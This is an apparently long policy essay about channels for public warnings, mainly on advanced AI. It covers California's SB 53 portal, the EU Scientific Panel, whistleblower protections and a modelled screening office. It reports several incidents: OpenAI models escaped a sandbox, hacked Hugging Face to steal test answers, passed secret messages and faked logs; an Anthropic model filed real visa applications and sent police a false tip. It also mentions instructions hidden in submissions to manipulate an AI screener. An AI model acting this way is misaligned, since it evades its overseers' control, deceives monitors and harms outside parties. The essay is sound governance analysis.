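Many American towns add fluoride to drinking water to protect teeth. The recommended level is 0.7 milligrams per litre. In November 2016 the environmental group Food & Water Watch, along with anti-fluoride campaigners and several parents, asked the EPA to ban the practice because it might harm children's brains.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | The EPA denied the petition, within the 90 days |
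| June 2020 | Judge Edward Chen held a first trial |
| Early 2024 | He held a second trial |
| September 2024 | He found an unreasonable risk of lower IQ in children and ordered the EPA to act |
| May 2026 | An appeals court threw out his decision |

The duty to publish reasons helped the petitioners at the start. The EPA denied their petition partly because it addressed only drinking water and not every use of the chemicals. Chen ruled in 2017 that the law did not require petitions to cover every use, which made it easier for everyone to petition under section 21.

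After the first trial, Chen put the case on hold until the federal National Toxicology Program finished its review of the research, although the two sides had agreed not to present that review. Both sides later asked him to decide on the evidence he already had, and he refused. When the program published the review in 2024, it concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. That is about twice the level in American water, and the reviewers could not tell whether 0.7 milligrams had any effect.

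The Biden administration appealed, and the Trump administration continued the appeal. The government won, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that its lawyers challenged Chen's procedure but not his scientific findings. In American courts the parties choose what evidence to present, and a judge is not supposed to look for more. The appeals judges accused Chen of a "takeover" of the case in their decision, which the plaintiffs attached to Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). The judges told him to rule again using only the record of the first trial and to reconsider whether the plaintiffs had the right to sue.

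Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* calls the decision narrow because the judges never considered whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams is dangerous. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Michael Connett, made a similar point in E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*. The decision also sets no precedent under the appeals court's rules.

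The order to use only the 2020 record may be good law, but it is an odd way to examine a warning. Chen must ignore both the review he waited for and newer studies that point the other way. The Campaign for Dental Health's *Appellate Court Rules in Favor of the EPA in Fluoride Matter* describes two of these studies. One, from November 2025, covered nearly 27,000 Americans and found slightly better school test results among children with the recommended level of fluoride. The other, from April 2026, found no evidence of lower IQ in teenagers. The campaign supports fluoridation and may have picked studies that suit it, but a judge deciding today should want to read them.

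The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Food & Water Watch, et al., Applicants v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) shows that a justice gave the plaintiffs until 18 October to ask the Court to hear the case. Natural News' *Appeals court reversal on fluoride ruling faces rehearing challenge* (2026) reports that they asked the appeals court to reconsider on 12 November. Natural News has often published false health claims, so its report needs confirmation.

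The petitioners got their answer in three months, but ten years later they still have no final ruling. They have had more help from a sponsor, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of fluoridation, than from the courts. The EPA is now reviewing the science under a separate law on drinking water. Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride* carries the agency's announcement of its plan for assessing fluoride's toxicity.

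Experts interviewed for *EPA ‘in a really tough spot’ after landmark fluoride ruling* (Borst and Willson, 2024) also worried that Chen's 2024 ruling could bring the agency a flood of new petitions. The cost of scientists and lawyers has so far kept most people from filing petitions. If AI makes plausible ones cheap to write, the EPA could find it impossible to meet a 90-day deadline that is workable for a handful a year.

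### Eighteen million fake comments

American agencies already have experience answering messages that take almost no effort to send. Before issuing most rules, they must invite public comments and respond to the significant points people raise. These comments differ from unsolicited warnings, but they show the pressure a duty to answer has to withstand.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million comments. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

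| Source | Fake comments |
|---|---|
| A campaign for repeal, paid for by broadband companies | 8.5 million |
| One 19-year-old student who opposed repeal | 7.7 million |
| Other fictitious names, from senders her office could not identify | 1.6 million |

The broadband companies had hired marketing firms to find real supporters by offering gift cards and other rewards. Most of the firms made up the responses, often using the names and addresses of real people who had never heard of the campaign. The student used software to invent names. Three of the firms paid more than $4 million in penalties, long after the FCC had repealed the rule.

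The fakes probably made little difference to that decision, because an agency is not supposed to count comments as votes. It must respond to a well-argued objection even if only one person raises it, but not to "I oppose this", however many copies it receives. Staff could have missed a good objection among 22 million messages, but copies are easy to remove. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, filtered out the form letters and duplicates and found about 800,000 original comments. More than 99 per cent of them opposed the repeal.

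In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended ways to handle mass comments, comments generated by computers and comments sent under false names. Agencies can use software to group identical comments and publish one example with a count. They can also require senders to pass a test that is hard for a program, and let people remove comments that someone else sent in their name. The EPA has long published a single sample from each mass comment campaign.

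Machine-written comments can defeat the grouping software because each can be worded differently. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, demonstrated this in 2019, when language models were far weaker than they are now. He submitted 1,001 generated comments to a federal website about a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, and they made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

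An agency can still group comments by the point they make, whoever or whatever wrote them. Suppose 10,000 messages contain 200 distinct arguments, and each argument takes three hours to answer carefully. Answering all the arguments would take 600 hours, plus the time for sorting. Replying to each message separately, at 15 minutes each, would take 2,500 hours. If someone used software to multiply the messages by ten without adding a new argument, answering the arguments would still take 600 hours, but separate replies would take 25,000, or about a year's work for 14 people.

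This defence fails if the software produces new arguments as well. An agency could then face thousands of different objections, each plausible enough to need an answer, much as curl's maintainers face machine-written bug reports that are mostly accurate. The agency would have to decide which arguments an expert should review, and a court might later find that it had ignored an important one.

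## The channels open to warnings about advanced AI in 2026

Under a law that took effect in January 2026, anyone who thinks an advanced AI system has caused a disaster can report it to the State of California through a web page. The state does not have to read the report. A person who petitions the EPA about a chemical has a right to a decision within 90 days. None of the channels in the table gives the public a comparable right for warnings about AI.

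| Channel | Who may submit | What they have to show | Who reads it | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's incident portal | Anyone | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, if the report comes from the public |
| EU qualified alert | The EU's Scientific Panel | Reason to suspect a serious risk from a general-purpose model | The European AI Office | Nothing, but the office may investigate |
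| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a model's provider | A suspected breach of the EU's AI Act | The European AI Office | The sender can get updates through a secure inbox |
| Company channels required by California | Employees who manage serious AI risks | A good-faith belief that there is a grave danger or a breach of the law | The company | Monthly updates to the sender |

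### Reporting an incident to California

The law behind the portal is California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A report has to contain four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
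- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A developer can easily supply all four, but an outsider often can't, because companies seldom disclose how much computing power they used to train a model or how they use it internally. The list also leaves out details that would help someone check the claim, such as the model's version and a copy of its output, which a good flaw report would include.

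Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal and invites developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

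The Office of Emergency Services "shall review" reports from developers but "may review" reports from the public. It has no duty to reply to either group. The law therefore allows it to leave every public report unread, although nothing suggests that it does so.

Outsiders will also find it hard to learn how the office uses its discretion. CalMatters (2025) notes that people can't obtain incident reports from companies or their employees through public records requests. The state may pass these reports to the legislature and the governor, sometimes with parts blacked out. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary of anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Until the first summary, it does not have to give any count. Even then, the summary could understate how many warnings arrived, because it would not have to include a report from a member of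 the public that nobody opened.

Secrecy may make a company more willing to admit a failure, since its rivals can't read the report. But the state has few ways to find out about failures that a company doesn't report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic method for checking compliance. Enforcement will depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

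Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. If the chance of being caught were 10 per cent, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000. A company that expected reporting to cost more than that in legal fees, delays and scrutiny would have no financial reason to report. Tips make concealment riskier, but only if someone reads them, so leaving them unread also weakens the law's reporting requirement for companies.

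SB 53 also requires developers to publish, before or when they release a new frontier model, a way for outsiders to contact them. Developers don't have to answer. This is probably the best place to start for someone who has found a flaw in one product, since the company can reproduce and fix it, but it is a poor place to report that the company is hiding something.

### The OpenAI hack and the reporting threshold

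The definition of a critical safety incident was first seriously tested in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route out was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the hacking test.

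At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The table compares the hack with the four kinds of critical safety incident in the statute.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Did the hack fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them | Death or injury | No |
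| A catastrophic risk comes true | Yes | Apparently not, as nobody reported damage on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the incident has to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguably |

Under this law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The hack involved conduct of this kind, but it seems to have caused far too little harm to meet the definition.

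The law also excludes some safety evaluations, but only from the fourth kind of incident, and only if they were designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED reports that the exclusion covers evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so a model's deception of OpenAI's monitors during the test might still count as an incident.

There is evidence that this happened. A late-August report from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Snow spoke more than two weeks before the report came out. A lawyer could still argue that the faked logs were not aimed at OpenAI or did not raise the risk of a catastrophe enough, but the answer is less obvious than it seemed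 at the hearing.

Hugging Face would have had trouble using the public channel. It detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that an AI agent seemed to be responsible, but OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own test until days later. Before that, Hugging Face could have given the date and a good description, but it couldn't have named the developer, shown that a frontier model was involved or known that the model was in internal use. A bystander would have even less chance of completing the form.

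The episode became public because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it. OpenAI also decided how much the outside investigators could examine. They looked at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to study how well its safeguards or its response had worked. If the law had required a report on the May activity, the state would have received it by the middle of June, about a month before Hugging Face's announcement.

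A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the threshold, saying SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is reasonable, but the current definition leaves out most near misses, which may be far more common than harmful events.

A somewhat wider rule probably wouldn't overwhelm the office. California's government speaks of "dozens" of recent cases in which models escaped a testing environment and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. If there were 50 such cases in a year and each took an analyst a week, one person could handle them all. The number of reports from the public is much harder to predict, and some people will use AI to write theirs.

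Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, after eight members of Congress had called its concerns "hypothetical". Whether or not Wiener is right about its wording, SB 1047 would have required outside audits, which can reveal problems that a company has not reported. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that legislators also narrowed SB 53 before passing it, so that some kinds of incident count only if harm has occurred.

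### New York, Illinois and California's plans

Two other states have passed laws similar to California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares them with California's. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

| State | Where developers send reports | Usual deadline | In force |
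|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |

The legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists New York's shorter deadline among the main differences. The RAISE Act also gives the new office power to write detailed rules. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from another law firm, Morrison Foerster, says New York must accept incident reports from the public, with the same four items as in California.

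Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The source for the 72-hour deadline is a summary by the Illinois Senate GOP. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also includes a yearly audit of the largest developers by an independent third party. An auditor with access to a company's records might find a faked activity log that no outsider could have known about, but a yearly audit could come months after the event.

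A second state with a public channel gives an outsider another chance to have a report read. This is more useful when the first state didn't read the report, because New York and California use the same definition of catastrophic risk and so won't judge reports independently. If one state puts a report aside because nobody was hurt, the other has the same reason to do so.

California may soon widen its own law. On 18 November, Newsom's office released recommendations from a review he had ordered in September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state would expand incident reporting, set basic standards for all AI companies and require independent testing while they train and use their models. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI systems that design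 their own successors.

Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. A shutdown power would give the state a strong reason to read incident reports within hours, because it could act on them. It would also make a false alarm much more harmful. Under the earlier rule, an official needs far more evidence to shut down a model that millions of people use than to call its developer.

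Even with better laws, the office will still have to decide how to sort what it receives. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

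SB 53 lets the office accept a federal reporting system in place of its own if the federal standards are at least as strict, even if developers using that system send nothing to California. The state could eventually have reports from the public but none from developers to compare them with.

### The EU's Scientific Panel

The European Union relies on experts to warn it about advanced AI. On 1 June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 members to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act requires members to be independent of AI providers and to publicly declare their interests.

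Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, the class of models with the strictest duties. The alert must name a contact at the model's provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

The panel can identify a concrete risk even if nobody has been hurt. If models that escaped a sandbox and attacked another company were available in Europe, the panel could have treated them as evidence of such a risk without estimating the damage or working out whether the models had deceived anyone. The panel may also include information it gathered on its own initiative, which could mean a warning from a stranger.

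An alert allows the Commission to investigate through the AI Office. It can demand documents, question the provider and test the model, if necessary with access to its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But under the Act, the Commission "may" use these powers after an alert and does not have to. Article 90 does not require it to publish alerts either, so an outsider may never learn that the panel has raised one.

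An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, which makes false alerts unlikely. Suppose this takes 31 of the 60 members, each judging independently. If each member had a 20 per cent chance of believing a false warning, it would almost never win a majority. If each had a 60 per cent chance of believing a genuine warning, it would pass more than nine times in ten. If the evidence were less clear and that chance fell to 45 per cent, it would pass less than one time in five. Yet a danger that nearly half of a group of independent experts consider real would usually deserve an inquiry. In practice the members will discuss a case before voting, so one persuasive colleague could move the result either way.

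Most outside warnings will face an earlier obstacle, because the Act gives the public no right to petition the panel. A sender has to find a member willing to sponsor the warning by raising it. A stranger can at least use the declarations of interest to decide whom to write to. If each of the 60 members read 20 unsolicited messages a year, that would be 1,200 in total, or 12 per cent of the 10,000 warnings in the earlier example. A researcher who has met a member at a conference will probably do better than one who hasn't.

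A company that builds its product on someone else's model has a more formal route to the AI Office. It can file a reasoned complaint that the model's provider has broken the Act. Anyone can complain about a breach to a national market surveillance authority, but the Commission alone can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so the national authority might only be able to pass the complaint along. Both routes are for breaches of the law, so someone who thinks a model is dangerous even though its provider has obeyed every rule would do better with the panel.

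Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and lists cyberattacks among its examples. A case like the Hugging Face hack fits that description much more easily than it fits SB 53.

### The federal testing centre

The US government has a body that could test many outside claims about AI models. Its staff already test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. It belongs to NIST, the agency that once screened the public's energy inventions. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It has since become CAISSI.

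In 2025 the Commerce Department described the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing AI. Companies give it access under voluntary agreements. Congress has not given the centre a public portal like California's, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Mission Local. An outsider can write to the centre or respond to one of NIST's public consultations, but no law requires anyone to assess or answer an unsolicited warning.

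This separates the people who can judge a warning from the people who receive it. If a student found a way around a model's safeguards, CAISI's testers could probably confirm it within days. California's emergency office would have to accept her report, but it was not set up to test AI models, and a bypassed safeguard that had hurt nobody would seldom count as a critical safety incident. Amazon's chief executive, by contrast, could take a similar finding straight to the White House in June.

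The centre also has limited independence because it is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. An outsider whose warning contradicts the administration's policy has reason to doubt that the centre could publish a finding that supports the warning. The EU's panel is better protected because its members can raise an alert without a request from the Commission, although the Commission chose them and decides what to do next.

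### Employees

In all these places the company has most of the evidence, so its employees are often the only people who could give a warning in time. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did little to help because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried the employees were not yet regulated.

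SB 53 addresses part of that complaint by barring a developer from punishing or silencing a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if no law has been broken and no harm has occurred, so it covers cases that the incident portal does not.

The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update each sender monthly on the investigation. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director a report accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the warning contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning. The court can order the company to pay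 a successful employee's legal fees.

The main weakness is that the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group might be the first to notice a faked log, but she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. The Assembly's analysis also records that amendments removed contractors from the protection. AI companies often use contractors to test their models.

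SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list does not include journalists, independent researchers or the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the incident portal. An employee who used the portal to report a danger that broke no law might therefore have less protection than one who sent the same report to the attorney general. The 2024 letter had asked companies to let employees raise concerns with a suitable independent organisation, which could have checked claims before passing them to a regulator.

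Employees have also kept using public channels. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over safety. A general call to slow down may not fit any of the official forms, because it doesn't have to allege a breach or identify a specific incident.

The European AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider, which can include contractors, can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any EU language. They can answer the office's questions anonymously through a secure inbox, which makes a vague report more useful. If Markopolos had sent his complaint this way, an investigator could have asked him which trading records to request without knowing who he was. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower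 directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security even if no law had been broken. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to court if the department took longer than 180 days to decide. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

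## A screening system for AI warnings, worked through

California's emergency office may leave an outsider's report unread, and an outsider can reach the EU's Scientific Panel only through a willing member. Several published proposals would do more for outsiders. To compare them, suppose a graduate student who knows nobody in government finds a way to make a public AI model give effective help with a dangerous pathogen.

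### What the published proposals would do with her warning

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (June 2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a single American office to receive reports of AI abilities that can do serious harm as well as good. They adapted the idea from how software companies handle vulnerabilities. "Finders", such as developers and independent researchers, would report to a coordinator, who would pass serious reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. Under this system, the student would fill in an online form, and the coordinator would send it to a working group on biological weapons. If the group found a threat of hundreds or thousands of deaths, the case would go to the president and the National Security Council.

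O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. They expected most of these to come from five to ten leading AI companies. Independent reporters might send more reports, with lower credibility, but some could be important. To speed up sorting, companies and known experts could use an electronic signature to mark their reports as high priority. The student wouldn't have one, so her report could wait behind theirs.

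The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, published a shorter version of the plan, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. It would put the coordinator in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then collecting test results from AI companies under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A full report under this plan would list every dangerous-capability test run on the model and the computing power used to train it. A developer has this information, but the student has only her inputs and the model's answers.

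For urgent cases like hers, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggested a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. A separate unit would alert national security advisers, and regular drills would test the arrangements.

The opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) focuses on what senior leaders would do. Its author led CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, from 2021 to 2025. Leaders from AI companies would meet intelligence and security officials every week as an AI risks council. They would ask what was "the most dangerous plausible story" behind recent incidents and send a classified assessment to one senior White House official. That official could order tests, convene an emergency response or take the gravest risks to the president.

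Having one accountable official makes it harder for a warning to circulate without anyone deciding what to do. But the student's report would reach the council only if a member brought it. A group that looks for the most dangerous plausible story every week will also find many false ones, so the official would need a record of how earlier assessments turned out.

The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* sets out seven steps for governments, from spotting new risks to putting recommendations into budgets. It deals with whole categories of risk and has no procedure for one student's report. Its case studies are more useful on what happens after officials identify a danger. The US Department of Homeland Security lacks a robust way to notice when a risk has changed and alert its leaders. Korea's government reminds agencies of its recommendations every six months. The agencies don't have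 to comply, but the reminders have contributed to some changes in regulation.

The White House task force is building its own reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has until mid-February to decide how the government should handle advanced AI, and that Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, is designing the system for AI companies. The task force will also reach out to consumers and public interest groups, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (Fortune, 2026). That could help an organised group, but it doesn't give the student anywhere to send her report.

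### One office and three tests

These plans mostly concern who should receive a warning. The following example, with hypothetical figures throughout, illustrates how many true warnings an office might lose. The office receives 20,000 submissions a year, about 20 of which describe real dangers.

The office sorts submissions into demonstrated flaws, patterns of incidents and arguments about future systems, because each needs a different test. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, gives a similar reason for separating incident reporting from other kinds of information sharing. It warns that a system that doesn't distinguish between them may be too broad to act on.

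Software first groups submissions that make the same claim, and a person spends three minutes on each to check the grouping. This reduces 20,000 submissions to 5,000 cases.

For a demonstrated flaw, the first reader reruns the input on the same version of the model, as many times as the claimed failure rate requires. If the flaw appears, a specialist judges how much harm it could do. A report goes to a specialist the same day if it concerns stolen model weights, a developer losing control of a model, or a model helping with weapons of mass destruction. The student's report would qualify for same-day review. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three triggers, because officials who wait for proof of harm may be too late to prevent it.

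For a pattern of incidents, the first reader checks whether reports of one kind of failure have risen above their usual level and looks for a shared cause. Gomez and colleagues give the example of fake sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, which produced about 6,700 an hour at the peak. Any one image might rate as only moderately severe, so the case passed their severity test only when they assessed the images together. Other harms are continuous. According to OpenAI, for example, about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Escalating every such harm would raise alarms constantly, so Gomez and colleagues propose escalating one only when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally.

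Pooling also requires people to use the same labels. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes new federal guidance that defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. In one recent case, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The guidance also defines near misses, so companies could report those under a common heading.

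The first reader checks whether an argument about future systems includes a mechanism, a prediction that can be checked soon and that sceptics would reject, and something the government could do now. A specialist then looks for the weakest step in the argument. The office keeps predictions from rejected arguments on file and reopens a case if its prediction comes true. CISA's scheme for sorting software flaws, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend adapting to AI, has a similar category called "Track".

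The table gives the assumed error rates. A flaw or pattern counts as a real danger if a full investigation would confirm it is serious. Nobody can yet confirm an argument about future systems, so it counts if a full expert panel would judge the danger serious enough to act on.

| | Demonstrated flaw | Pattern of incidents | Argument about future systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading, time per case | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
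| Real dangers passed at first reading | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Other cases passed at first reading | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Specialist review, time per case | 10 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Real dangers passed by specialists | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Other cases passed by specialists | 5% | 5% | 10% |

With these rates, the year's submissions would shrink as follows, in rounded figures.

| | Flaws | Patterns | Arguments | All |
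|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 9,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Cases after merging | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cases passed at first reading | 310 | 104 | 102 | 515 |
| Cases on the official's short list | 25 | 9 | 11 | 45 |
| Real dangers among the submissions | 12 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Real dangers on the short list | 9.7 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 14.8 |

The named official would receive 45 cases a year, just under one a week, and a third of them would be real dangers. The office would miss about five of the 20 real dangers, including half of those reported through arguments.

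Merging would take 1,000 hours a year, first reading 3,500, and specialist review 7,200. If each person has 1,500 hours a year for casework, the office would need about eight people.

### The assumption that matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Real dangers on the short list | False alarms on the short list | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 30 | 11,700 |
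| First readers pass twice as many of the other cases | 14.8 | 60 | 18,700 |
| Specialists repeat the first reader's verdict in one case in ten | 15.0 | 77 | 11,700 |
| First readers pass half as many real dangers | 7.4 | 30 | 11,600 |
| Only ten real dangers exist | 7.4 | 30 | 11,600 |

If first reading produced more false alarms, the office would need almost five more people. If the software failed to merge half the duplicates, the workload would also rise, to 12,500 cases and 9,500 hours of first reading. The office would notice either problem quickly, because its backlog would grow.

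The first readers' sensitivity matters most, because they could miss half the real dangers without anyone noticing. The official would receive the same short list as in a year with only ten real dangers, and couldn't check it against the true number of dangers, which nobody knows. After the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face, CNAS (2026), a security think tank, suggested that policymakers and the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg".

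Sensible-looking criteria can exclude serious cases. When Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents, they discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a credible warning that had already failed to get through once. Their criteria select cases that need an international response, so a discarded case might still deserve national attention. An office with only one set of criteria would need another way to catch such cases.

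### AI as the first reader

An AI system could do the first reading. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to classify reports in the AI Incident Database. In preliminary spot-checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents. A few ratings differed by much more, sometimes because the original reports were thin or inconsistent.

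Suppose the tool's rating was too low in half of those disagreements, and each low rating pushed a serious case below the cut-off. The tool would then miss 10 per cent of real dangers, the same as the share of demonstrated flaws that the office's human readers are assumed to miss. But the human may have been wrong in some of the disagreements. The tool also used a model from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. The spot-checks compared severity ratings, so they are only indirect evidence of how many serious warnings an AI reader would reject.

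People will also try to manipulate an AI reader. A sender can hide instructions to the model in a submission, or keep rewording a worthless warning until it passes. If each version has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, 20 versions give an 88 per cent chance that at least one does. Merging the versions into one case removes most of this advantage. Mylius found that commentary in the reports contributed to errors, so in his design the model rates severity from a structured list of harms without seeing the commentary. This removes some of the persuasive language, but the sender can still invent the facts.

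The sender may be an AI agent. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. If an office knows that a submission came from an AI agent, it could ask whoever runs the agent to confirm it before a specialist reviews it.

Using a developer's model to screen warnings about that developer creates a conflict of interest. The model's training might make it more lenient towards the company, even if nobody intended this. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company might also be able to read a complaint from one of its employees. The office could run models on its own machines and never let a model reject a warning about its maker.

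It could also test for bias by submitting realistic warnings that differ only in the company named. With 200 test warnings under each name, it would have about a four in five chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90 to 80 per cent. Using a rival's model would still leave a conflict of interest, because the rival may benefit if the warning is believed. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, as human readers do.

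At this volume, letting AI reject cases without human review would save the office little, since the first reading takes just over two people's time. AI would be more useful for grouping submissions and trying to reproduce reported flaws, where a person can check the results. If senders used AI to produce ten times as many distinct arguments, the office would need 18 more people to keep the same procedure, and it might have to let AI do the first reading.

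### A second route past the first reader

In the illustration, first readers drop about three of the 20 real dangers. The office could let 30 outside researchers each send five cases a year straight to specialists. These 150 cases would take about 2,100 hours, or the work of 1.4 people for a year. That would cost about $750,000 a year at the cost per head in O'Brien and colleagues' budget. If a third of the senders with real but rejected warnings found one of these researchers, specialists would see about one more real danger a year. The scheme is worth its cost if catching that danger saves $10 million, as in the earlier example.

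People and machines may also notice different things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The study covered service failures, not warnings from outsiders, but it is a reason to keep a route for warnings that doesn't depend on software.

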